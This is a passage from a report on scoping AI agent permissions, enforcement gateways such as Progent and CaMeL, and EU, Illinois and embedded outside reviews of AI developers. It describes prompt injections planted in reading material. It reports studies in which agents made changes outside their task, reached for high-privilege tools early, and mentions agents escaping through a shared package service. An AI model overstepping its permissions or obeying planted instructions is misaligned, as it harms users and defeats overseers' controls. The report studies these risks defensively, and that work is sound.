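For example, the clinic's agent might be allowed to save letter templates in a shared folder, where a nightly job opens every template and runs any code it finds, using an administrator's account. The first round gives "save a template", the second gives "run code as an administrator", and the third gives everything an administrator can do, including changing the dose limits. Goel describes the same pattern in software companies, where an agent confined to a sandbox can start an automated pipeline that tests and releases code. The pipeline has production credentials, so the agent can in effect release software.

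Following each permission separately is not enough, because two harmless permissions can combine into a harmful one. Suppose the clinic's agent has these two:

- It can read any patient's record, which by itself discloses nothing to outsiders.
- It can send a text message to any phone number, which by itself can't disclose a record it has never seen.

An agent with permission to read any patient's record and permission to message any phone number can send any patient's record to anyone with a phone. An assessor who rated each permission separately might rate both as low risk. The number of combinations also grows quickly. An agent that can read from 12 private sources and send to 5 outside destinations has 17 permissions but 60 possible routes for a leak.

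A stranger can cause a leak through a *prompt injection*, an instruction planted in material an agent will read, such as "send the patient's file to this number" in a scanned letter. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Goel cites, calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". According to *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, an attacker who manipulates an agent with several overlapping tools gains the combined capabilities of all of them.

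Splitting the two permissions between two agents doesn't necessarily prevent the leak. One agent might read records and write summaries to a shared folder, and the other might send whatever is in that folder. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for such combinations across a company's agents at the design stage.

Removing one half of a combination of permissions is enough to break it. The clinic could allow the agent to send only one fixed sentence, saying that a prescription is ready, and only to the phone number in the patient's record. The agent could still read records and send messages, but it could not put a record into a message.

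### A procedure for scoping permissions

The assessor can turn all this into a procedure with seven steps.

1. **List the credentials and tools**, including unused ones and any credentials in the environment. Software can help: Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, present a program that searches the code of MCP servers for risky capabilities and also runs the servers in a sandbox to watch what they do.
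2. **Work out the effective permission**, including combinations.
3. **Mark each action as reversible or not**, and note whom it affects. Sharma and colleagues use both properties to rank actions. Their lowest rank of excess action is a reversible one that affects only the user, and the highest is an irreversible one that affects other people or moves money.
4. **Compare the permissions granted with the permissions used.** Logs from a few months of normal work show which ones the agent exercised.
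5. **Remove the excess**, or narrow a permission that is broader than its use.
6. **Place enforcement outside the model**, in ordinary software that checks each action before it happens.
7. **Classify the enforcing component** by the worst action it holds back.

Here is how steps 3 to 5 might look for the clinic, with invented counts for 90 days.

| Permission | Can staff undo the action? | Times used | Decision |
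|---|---|---|---|
| Read the record of the patient who asked | A leak would be permanent | 250,000 | Keep |
| Read any other patient's record | A leak would be permanent | 0 | Remove |
| Save a draft order | Yes | 250,000 | Keep |
| Write directly to the pharmacy's queue | Only until the patient takes the medicine | 0 | Remove |
| Text any phone number | No | 240,000, all to patients | Limit to the patient's own number and fixed wording |
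| Save letter templates | Yes, but a nightly job runs them | 2 | Remove, and let staff do it |

Logs don't always show which permissions the agent needs. It might need permission to withdraw a bad batch of orders only once every two years, so 90 days of logs would show that permission as unused. An action may also appear in the logs only because the agent took it by mistake. Someone who knows the work therefore has to review the comparison.

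The fifth step is also difficult because a job may have no single smallest permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) compares the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for their online services. In one of its cases, either of two Microsoft permissions is enough for a task, but neither covers everything the other does, and both have the same power rating on Microsoft's scale. The assessor can't pick the narrower one, so they have to ask which could do more harm in this deployment.

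At the clinic, a small gateway program between the agent and its tools could enforce the decisions. The gateway would be the only thing stopping the agent from sending the pharmacy an unchecked order, which can kill a patient. It therefore belongs in class 1, although the agent's language model is in class 2.

### What agents do with permissions they don't need

Excess permissions would matter less if agents didn't use them. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) tested whether agents use permissions their tasks don't require. They gave agents 618 tasks in a simulated world of nine apps, including email and payments. The agents could access every app and were allowed to read from any of them, but Lia and Dipta counted it as a violation if an agent tried to change something in an app its task didn't require.

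In one version of each suitable task, the researchers planted instructions to make a change in an app outside the task, and nothing blocked the change. Across 16 models, agents tried to make such a change in 24.5% of runs with the planted text and 0.5% of runs without it. Irreversible effects outside the task rose from 1.5% of runs to 25.2%.

More capable models tended to fail more tasks because of this hazard. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 96.6% of tasks without the planted request and 53.2% with it, whereas a small Qwen model's completion rate fell only from 39.8% to 38.9%. This may be partly because stronger agents look at more of their surroundings and so encounter more of the planted requests. A company that upgrades its model should not assume that the new one will use the old permissions better.

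The agents tried to change something outside the job in 0.5% of tasks, even though nobody was prompting them to stray. At that rate, a deployment with a million tasks a year would have 5,000 such attempts. However, Lia and Dipta built the tasks in a simulation, and no one has shown that the rate applies to real deployments.

Agents also choose powerful tools when weaker ones would do. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, wrote 544 scenarios that each offered six tools, three with ordinary privileges and three with high ones. Any of the six could complete the task. In one such scenario, an agent has to record an employee's new manager and can use the normal personnel system or overwrite the company database directly. The ordinary tools gave a temporary error the first time the agent tried them, as real services sometimes do.

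Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The problem got worse when ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. An unreliable service can therefore affect safety even if it returns only error messages.

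Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce their early use of powerful tools. Yang and colleagues applied one such method to two small models. Both became far more likely to refuse harmful requests, but the rate of early use fell only from 69% to 63% in one and rose from 50% to 61% in the other. Training aimed directly at early use worked better, but the rate was still 27% in one model and 19% in the best case.

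An easier approach is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, using the same 544 scenarios and eight models. They labelled each tool, for example "administer, cost 9/10", and this cut early use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Control labels in the same format, but about response times, did not have this effect.

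On most models, the labels alone mainly delayed the choice of a powerful tool until the ordinary ones had failed. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege necessary helped further. In the best combination, the agent completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. This is a large gain from a few words of text, but the agent still used a powerful tool or did not finish in almost half the scenarios. Parkinson and colleagues recommend using labels alongside outside enforcement, not instead of it.

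*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models in two agent designs, with 500 prompt-injection attacks on each combination. On average, 91% of attacks succeeded against agents that decided one step at a time, and 79% against agents that made a plan first. The attacks were carefully crafted, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday use, but they are a good reason not to rely on the model to prevent misuse of its permissions.

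### Tests of enforcement outside the model

Goel's small experiment tested outside controls on an agent running on GPT-5.1. The agent went through each of four scenarios ten times without protection and ten times with it. Deleting secret keys from the agent's environment cut unsafe behaviour from 100% of runs to none, and the agent still completed every task. Restricting the agent's tools cut unsafe behaviour from 40% to none, but task completion fell from 70% to 60%. Filtering malicious instructions out of the agent's reading material cut unsafe behaviour only from 90% to 50%. The percentages are rough because there were only ten runs per case, but removing authority worked better than filtering what the agent read.

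Researchers have built more general systems for the same purpose. Later studies most often use Progent and CaMeL, both from 2025, for comparison.

Progent has a language model write a list of permitted tools and inputs for each task. Ordinary code then checks every action against the list. The list can change during the task, but according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a change can only narrow the agent's options unless someone approves it.

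CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, divides the work between two language models. One makes a plan from the user's request alone, and the other handles untrusted text but cannot issue commands. A separate program runs the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can refuse, for example, to send money to an account number that appeared in a stranger's email.

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary office, banking and travel tasks and 629 cases that add an attack to a task. The results vary a great deal depending on who ran the test.

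| Who ran the test | Attacks that succeeded with Progent | Ordinary tasks completed with Progent | Ordinary tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each system's developers | 1.0% (39.9% without Progent) | 76.3% (79.4% without) | 77% (84% without) |
| Developers of a rival system, SecureClaw | 3.8% | 60.8% | 29.9% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Not measured | 87.6% (87.6% without) | 64.9% (86.6% without) |

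*ConfGuard* (2026) repeats the 77% figure for CaMeL, but *SecureClaw* (2026) reports less than half that for a version adapted to the researchers' own test software. Differences in the language models and the software around them probably explain much of the gap. A buyer should treat any single figure for lost tasks as a rough guide and measure the loss in their own deployment.

No newer system has clearly replaced these two. SecureClaw let through 20 fewer attacks than Progent and completed the same number of ordinary tasks, but its own developers ran the comparison. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in the same test. *PACE* (2026) lists several more recent monitors, including one that requires new authorization if someone edits an action after its approval.

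The usual tests have a blind spot, which led Sharma and colleagues to design a different one. A test attack can fail simply because the model ignored it, even if the enforcing software would have let the harmful action through. They therefore put actions directly to the enforcing software and recorded which ones it would allow. From the 97 AgentDojo tasks they generated more than 9,000 tests of actions that the task did not need. They then calculated the share that each system allowed, with more harmful actions counting for more:

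excess left open = (total weight of unneeded actions allowed) ÷ (total weight of all unneeded actions offered)

The four ranks of harm have weights of 1, 3, 9 and 27, so allowing one irreversible payment to a stranger counts as much as allowing 27 unnecessary views of a calendar.

| Enforcing system | Excess left open | Benchmark attacks it would allow | Ordinary tasks lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
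| Permission Assistant | 8% | 25 of 609 | 11 |
| CaMeL | 9% | 16 of 609 | 22 |
| Progent | 10% | 34 of 609 | 0 |
| AC4A | 11% | 46 of 609 | 35 |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30% | 74 of 581 | 3 |
| A simple list of permitted tool names | 36% | 99 of 609 | Not measured |

The first four are research systems, and they differ too little in excess to rank with confidence. Auto mode is already in use as part of Anthropic's coding agent. It left much more open than the others, but few tasks failed because of it. Sharma and colleagues could test it only on the actions that its agent did not refuse to propose.

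Progent and AC4A left almost the same share of excess permissions open, but task completion fell by 35 points with AC4A and didn't fall with Progent. So tight permissions don't have to make an agent much less useful, and a system that blocks a lot of legitimate work isn't necessarily safer. Progent's result depended on which model wrote its permission lists. With a smaller model, it left 13% of the excess open and task completion fell by 5 points.

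One of the tasks shows why a list of tool names is too coarse. A user asks the agent to raise a monthly rent payment to 1,200, the amount in the landlord's notice. The agent needs the tool that edits scheduled payments. An attacker who wants to redirect a different payment needs the same tool, so permission to use it allows both changes.

A permission list can be too loose even if it restricts inputs. When Sharma and colleagues tested the correct rent and three wrong amounts, Progent allowed all four, CaMeL refused all four, and Permission Assistant allowed only the correct one. Least privilege limits which actions an agent can take, but the agent can still do a permitted action badly, so the clinic would need its dose checker even with a perfect gateway. ConfGuard adds a similar check for industrial machinery, rejecting values that are physically inconsistent with a model of the machine.

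### Excess permissions in real systems

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, analysed the code of 2,562 MCP applications, which give agents access to tools. They found functions that use the network in 1,438 applications and system resources in 1,237. Less popular tools often contained a disproportionate share of high-risk operations. These figures count what the tools can do, and many of the tools may need network access to do their job.

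The code-hosting site GitHub offers an official MCP server with more than 90 tools, some of which delete files or logs. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), most of the programs that connect agents to such servers give users no easy way to allow only a safe subset of tools, and almost all automatically switch on new tools when a server adds them. An agent could gain the power to delete a whole code repository without anyone at the company approving it. An assessor's list of tools therefore needs either a technical lock to enforce it or a daily check against the tools actually available.

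The set of MCP servers that anyone can reach over the internet can change within days. *Exposed by Design* (2026) searched for such servers repeatedly in July 2026. Of 464 servers confirmed in one search, 193 were missing from the next, three days later.

The best comparisons of permissions granted with permissions needed come from ordinary cloud software. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) covers 789 applications whose developers had granted 538,390 permissions in total. An automated analysis found that the applications needed 1,896, or about 1 in 284. Much of the excess came from wildcards, which grant every permission of a certain kind at once. Just under half of the applications had more permissions than they needed, so the total reflects some extreme cases.

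*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub jobs had more permissions than they needed. Neither study measured AI agents, but agents often run on the same cloud accounts and inherit their permissions, so if a company hasn't cleaned up its accounts, its agents will probably start with far more permissions than they need. Ordinary software rarely uses its excess permissions because its code doesn't call for them, but an agent may try them when something else fails.

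### How narrow to make permissions

Developers and security specialists disagree about how tightly to restrict an agent. People who favour broad permissions argue that nobody can predict what a general-purpose agent will need. A coding assistant may have to read a single file for one task and reorganise a whole project for the next. If its permissions are too narrow, it either fails or asks for approval so often that people stop reading the requests.

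*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weaknesses in human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the agent's request for approval gave too little information to judge, for example because it named a script without saying what the script would do. Some reports fall into both groups.

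Past approvals are also a poor guide to what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or deadline pressure. A system that learns from those approvals could keep widening an agent's permissions without anyone deciding that it should.

Handing the approvals to another agent can also fail. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents that operate phones were shown the same suspicious calendar permission request during two different tasks. During a music task, three of the four models never granted it in 32 trials. During a calendar task, the same three granted it in 29 of 42 trials, and the fourth granted it every time. The agents seem to have judged the request partly by whether it fitted the task, and an attacker can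 easily write one that fits.

The argument for narrow permissions is that monitoring can be too slow to prevent harm. Broad permissions make safety depend more on the people and programs that watch the agent and intervene. As noted earlier, they must detect a problem, decide what to do and act before the harm is done. OpenAI's current targets allow up to an hour between a flag and a pause. That may be soon enough to restore a deleted file, but within seconds it could be too late to recover a payment or a leaked medical record.

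The clinic can sensibly base the agent's permissions on whether staff can undo an action. It can permit reversible actions fairly broadly and rely on logs and monitoring, but it needs a firm limit that applies before any irreversible action happens. This leaves few enough approval requests for a person to read properly. The clinic should still work out how many reversible actions the agent could take before anyone noticed, because undoing 50,000 changes may be impossible in practice.

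A sandbox also reduces the number of approval requests, because the agent can act freely inside it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut approval requests in Claude Code by 84%. This works only if the sandbox is configured correctly, and the incidents of 2026 showed how a configuration mistake can go unnoticed. The sandbox therefore needs independent assurance as strict as the approvals it replaced.

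### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of the evidence on enforcement involves AgentDojo's 97 tasks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) points out that the policies for Progent and CaMeL were written with full knowledge of the benchmark's tools and data. A company that deploys an agent for unpredictable work has less information when it writes its policies, so the agent may fail more tasks or keep more permissions it doesn't need. Sharma and colleagues also use AgentDojo. They labeled which actions each task needs, but the benchmark's own checks confirm only 27% of those labels, and the rest follow from rules they wrote themselves.

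Combinations of permissions get little attention in these tests. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL's policies check each action when it happens, using the information available then. Such a policy can miss a series of acceptable actions that together produce a forbidden result. Lia and Dipta never count reading as a violation and leave leaks of sensitive information for future work. Their test would therefore miss the clinic's example of reading a record and then texting it to a stranger, unless the text message itself fell outside the task.

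The tests are also short and mostly involve one agent. Yang and colleagues stop each run after five turns. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 22 attack studies and 11 benchmarks, found less evidence on groups of agents, on attacks that persist in an agent's memory, and on harm that develops over a long time. It covered only studies with published code or data, so other evidence may exist. Real permissions tend to grow over months as people add tools and forget to remove old ones, and a test that starts with a fixed set of tools can't measure that growth.

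An assessor can fill part of this gap locally by using Sharma's method. The clinic could take 100 real renewals and, at each step, send its gateway requests for actions that the renewal doesn't need, such as opening another patient's record or texting an unknown number. It should also request every action that the renewal does need, because a gateway that refuses everything would pass the first half of the test. The test doesn't require running an agent, so the clinic can repeat it whenever someone adds a tool or edits a permission.

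## What laws and independent reviews of AI systems cover

The clinic can test its own gateway at any time, but outsiders can usually examine only what a law or contract lets them see. The dependency analysis put the clinic's record feed, order-entry tool, configuration store and identity service in class 1, but the scope of most current laws and reviews depends on other factors, such as the type of product, the size of the developer, or the model.

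### The EU definition of a safety component

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a dependency analysis in Article 3(14), which defines a "safety component" as a component of a product or of an AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety, or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply both criteria.

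The safety-function route depends on what an AI system's provider, the company responsible for it, intends the system to do. The Commission judges that intention from the instructions, technical documents and sales material. Systems that qualify include a camera system that spots a person near an industrial robot and stops the robot, an AI system that supervises another safety system, and one that detects when a safety-related part is wearing out.

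An AI system can also be a safety component because of the harm its failure could cause, whatever the provider intended. The Commission gives the example of an AI system that adjusts the flame in a household gas appliance to save energy. Saving energy isn't a safety function, but the system is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. An AI system that only schedules the heating isn't a safety component if the worst result of a failure is a cold house or a larger bill.

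The European Commission gives further examples on both sides of the line.

| AI system | Intended purpose | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas monitor that can order a shutdown | Safety | Yes | It performs a safety function |
| Lift-door timing | Efficient service | Yes | A malfunction could injure someone |
| Targeting for a crop sprayer | Using less chemical | Yes | It could spray people nearby |
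| Music recommendations in a toy | Entertainment | No | A bad choice of song endangers nobody |
| Irrigation planning on a farm robot | Better use of water | Normally no | A failure would not usually endanger anyone |

The definition matches the three scoping questions fairly well. The failure route covers components that can start harm, and the safety-function route covers safeguards. The Commission also counts false positives and timing errors as malfunctions, so a component that acts without a valid demand can qualify. Support components are partly covered because preventing a protective response can endanger people. If a safeguard depends on an AI component, that component could qualify even if its maker did not consider it safety equipment.

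The definition is narrower in other ways. The Commission excludes purely financial loss and reputational harm, and the danger has to be more than theoretical. A leak of the clinic's patient records might not count, although any real clinic would list it among the harms.

A provider can largely control whether a component qualifies under the safety-function route, because it writes the documents that state the component's purpose. It could avoid the label by calling a monitor a "quality tool". This is harder under the failure route, where the Commission treats the system's architecture and ways of failing as the main evidence, and an outsider can check both by tracing cut sets.

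The European Commission published the guidelines as a draft for comment in May 2026. The final version could change the examples, so anyone relying on them should check the current text of the guidelines and the Act.

### Why most supporting software falls outside Article 6(1)

A safety component isn't automatically "high-risk", the class with the Act's strictest duties. Article 6(1) sets two conditions, and both must hold. First, the AI system must be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as those on machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices and vehicles, or a safety component of such a product. Second, the product must need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the legal requirements. Some laws let manufacturers do the check themselves if they follow official EU standards, but the Commission says that taking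 this option doesn't change the product's class.

An AI part's legal class therefore may not match how much harm it could cause. For example, two appliances might each have an AI part that could start a fire if it malfunctioned. If EU law requires an outside assessment for only one of the appliances, only that appliance's AI part is high-risk under Article 6(1). The Commission defends this as a way to build on existing product rules and avoid burdening low-risk products unnecessarily. That is reasonable for products that regulators have ranked for decades, but they have no such history with AI agents.

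If EU law treats the clinic's prescription agent as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, the agent will be high-risk. But Article 6(1) classifies only AI systems, so it does not cover the clinic's four class 1 components, which are all ordinary software. The outside body might still look at the record feed, because the Commission wants a safety component evaluated as part of the whole product's safety assessment, but the AI classification would not direct it to do so.

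An office assistant that deletes a company's customer records isn't part of any listed product, so Article 6(1) doesn't apply to it, however much damage it does. It could still be high-risk under Article 6(2), which covers uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. The water company's agent might qualify under Article 6(2), since Annex III also includes safety components in the supply of water. But the classification would apply only to the agent, not to the identity service that issues its logins.

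The high-risk label also has less effect on products in the second of Annex I's two sections, because only a few of the Act's articles apply to them. What an outsider examines in those products depends almost entirely on the older law for their sector.

### Audits in Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois instead regulates the developer. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). From 1 January 2028, developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries.

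Revenue is a simple test, but a poor measure of what a particular deployment could do. The clinic chain would not be required to have an audit, although it controls the record feed and the agent's permissions. The company that sells it the model might be required to have one, but may never have seen the feed.

A compliance audit also checks whether a company has met its obligations rather than whether a system is safe. Auditors will examine an identity service only if an obligation covers it. Before the first audits, a developer and its auditor would benefit from agreeing in writing whether those obligations cover internal agents, their tools and the services that support them.

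The federal government has relied on a voluntary pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed in late September 2026. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, as reported in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices.

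President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is one page long and does not specify how to conduct the reviews, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. A signatory could therefore keep its promise by having outsiders examine its entire internal network or spend six weeks examining one set of tests.

| Rule | What brings a system into scope | Who decides which components outsiders examine |
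|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 6(1) | It is a listed product or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment | Mostly the EU law for that product |
| Illinois SB 315 | Its developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Depends on the obligations that the auditor checks |
| White House accord | Its developer signed | The developer, in agreement with the evaluator |

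Courts may see more than any of these reviewers, because they can order a company to hand over records that a voluntary reviewer can only request. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations.

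### What outsiders have examined at OpenAI

Outside reviews have mostly tested models. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided remote access to the model, a setup guide for the software around it, and answers to a questionnaire. That was enough to measure the model's ability on software tasks, but it could not have revealed a wrong setting in OpenAI's internal network.

OpenAI has sometimes also defined which findings counted as relevant. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI tested whether someone could retrain one of its freely downloadable models to be dangerous. METR called the scope "intentionally narrow", and OpenAI's guidelines set out which recommendations would be in scope. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had to approve the published text of both reviews.

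Narrow tests have a technical justification. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that widening a test from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation to the result. That variation makes a reliable score harder to produce, but it matters less to an assessor tracing dependencies, who can see that an agent has an administrator's password without needing a score.

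METR and Redwood Research looked further inside OpenAI when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. Reuters reported that it grew to six days over three visits, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only for the last one, after they had pointed out gaps.

The reviewers also had far more material than they could read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The agents used in the review therefore needed checking too.

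METR and Redwood then tried out a more regular arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher. Reuters reporters Soni and Mehraj describe the terms:

- The two researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff.
- OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.
- OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary.
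- OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

In three weeks, two people found several new weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored and restricted its own agents. OpenAI's staff already knew these safeguards well, so the findings are good evidence that access to internal code is worth having.

The pilot is weaker evidence about how safe those safeguards are now. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding that system during the review. An assessor who wanted to rely on the result would have to repeat at least part of the review.

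### The remits of the embedded assessors

An embedded assessor works inside a developer for weeks or months, as an auditor might work in a bank. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such assessors "employee-like access". On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will ask whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI will provide selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems.

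**Goodfire** studies the internal workings of models. Its staff will monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to skilled help than to independent assurance.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, though OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader survey. The two organisations also intend to assess OpenAI's monitors but have not yet agreed on the scope.

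Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in trained models, under terms set out in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, with a longer one intended for early 2027. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff, and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. It will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

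Anthropic has also appointed the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. The table compares what each review covers, broken down by the parts of a deployment that a dependency analysis would list.

| Review | Models and training | Safety tests | Monitoring | Permissions and supporting services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, summer pilot | Not public | Not public | Yes | Partly: restrictions on coding agents |
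| Apollo Research | Selected models and training data | Yes | Yes | Not public |
| Goodfire | Model internals and training runs | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| METR, embedded | One training run | Records from that run | Records from that run; wider review not agreed | Not public |
| Transluce | Selected models | Yes | Not public | Not public |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

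The last column is nearly empty. Assessors may still examine components where the entry is "Not public", because OpenAI has said that they can receive source code and technical documents where an evaluation needs them. OpenAI's own security staff presumably examine these components as well. But none of the four published remits at OpenAI is about the identity services, configuration stores or package servers that its safeguards depend on. The agents that reached Hugging Face got out through a shared package service.

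The remits still cover things that a dependency analysis of a customer's deployment could easily miss. A flaw in a model's training reaches every deployment that uses the model, including the clinic's. The clinic cannot inspect a training run itself, so it has to rely on an organization such as METR or Apollo to do so. But it cannot treat their reports as assurance for its own record feed.

These reviews also mostly leave out people and decisions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The control analysis described earlier found that public documents often do not name who can pause or restrict a model. An embedded assessor could find this out by interviewing staff, if the remit allowed it.

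### Who pays the assessor, and who can overrule them

All of these assessors would count as separate organisations, the most independent category in IEC 61508, but a separate organisation can still have reasons to be lenient with its client.

The clearest example is Accenture. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with the firm and Claude training for about 30,000 of its staff. Accenture therefore earns money by helping customers use Claude, and it could lose business if one of its findings delayed a new Claude model. Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

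The objection seems generally right to me, though it doesn't show that Accenture will do poor work. Anthropic could answer part of it by publishing the terms. In September it said it was still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report. It was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that "the problem, as always, is money". Small nonprofits have fewer conflicts of interest, but they are short of staff and someone has to pay them.

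Dependence on access can influence even an assessor who takes no money. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had affected their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report. Other assessors who need to be invited back must feel the same pressure.

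### The argument over access

Developers mainly fear losing trade secrets. People familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic worry about evaluators taking confidential information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch embedded evaluation teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Security is another concern, since a detailed account of a weak safeguard would help an attacker.

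The same information can be a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, how a company trains its models may be its most valuable secret and also the reason that a model cheats on tests. The OpenAI agreement allows evidence behind Apollo's conclusions to be redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

The two companies and the evaluators also disagree about who controls the text of the reports. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators.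 OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter setting out evaluators' minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. METR wrote in October that researchers studying an unreleased model would ideally see as much code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, Mother Jones reported. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

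If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected to this rule in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She also pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments.

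Von Arx's point matters for scoping because a system diagram can omit a dependency that only one engineer knows about, such as a server they restart every Monday. That engineer may also be afraid to speak up. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for mishandling sensitive information, but two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the dismissals could reasonably make other employees more cautious.

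Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Some rule like this is sensible, because employees can be mistaken. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

That right to describe the gaps is the most useful improvement on the summer pilot, whose researchers could not independently disclose redactions. Transluce will also publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can then tell whether an assessor found nothing wrong with a component or never saw it.

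An evaluator may also want to keep its test questions private from the developer, who could otherwise train a model to answer them. In a pilot that MINT Research describes, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts.

Much of the argument over access happens before the assessor knows what to ask for. The assessor would do better to ask first for a list of the deployment's components, what each relies on, and who can change it. The developer could show this list on site, on its own devices, without revealing training methods or the model itself. The assessor could then choose which components to examine. If the developer refused access to one, the published report could name the type of component and the safeguard that depends on it.
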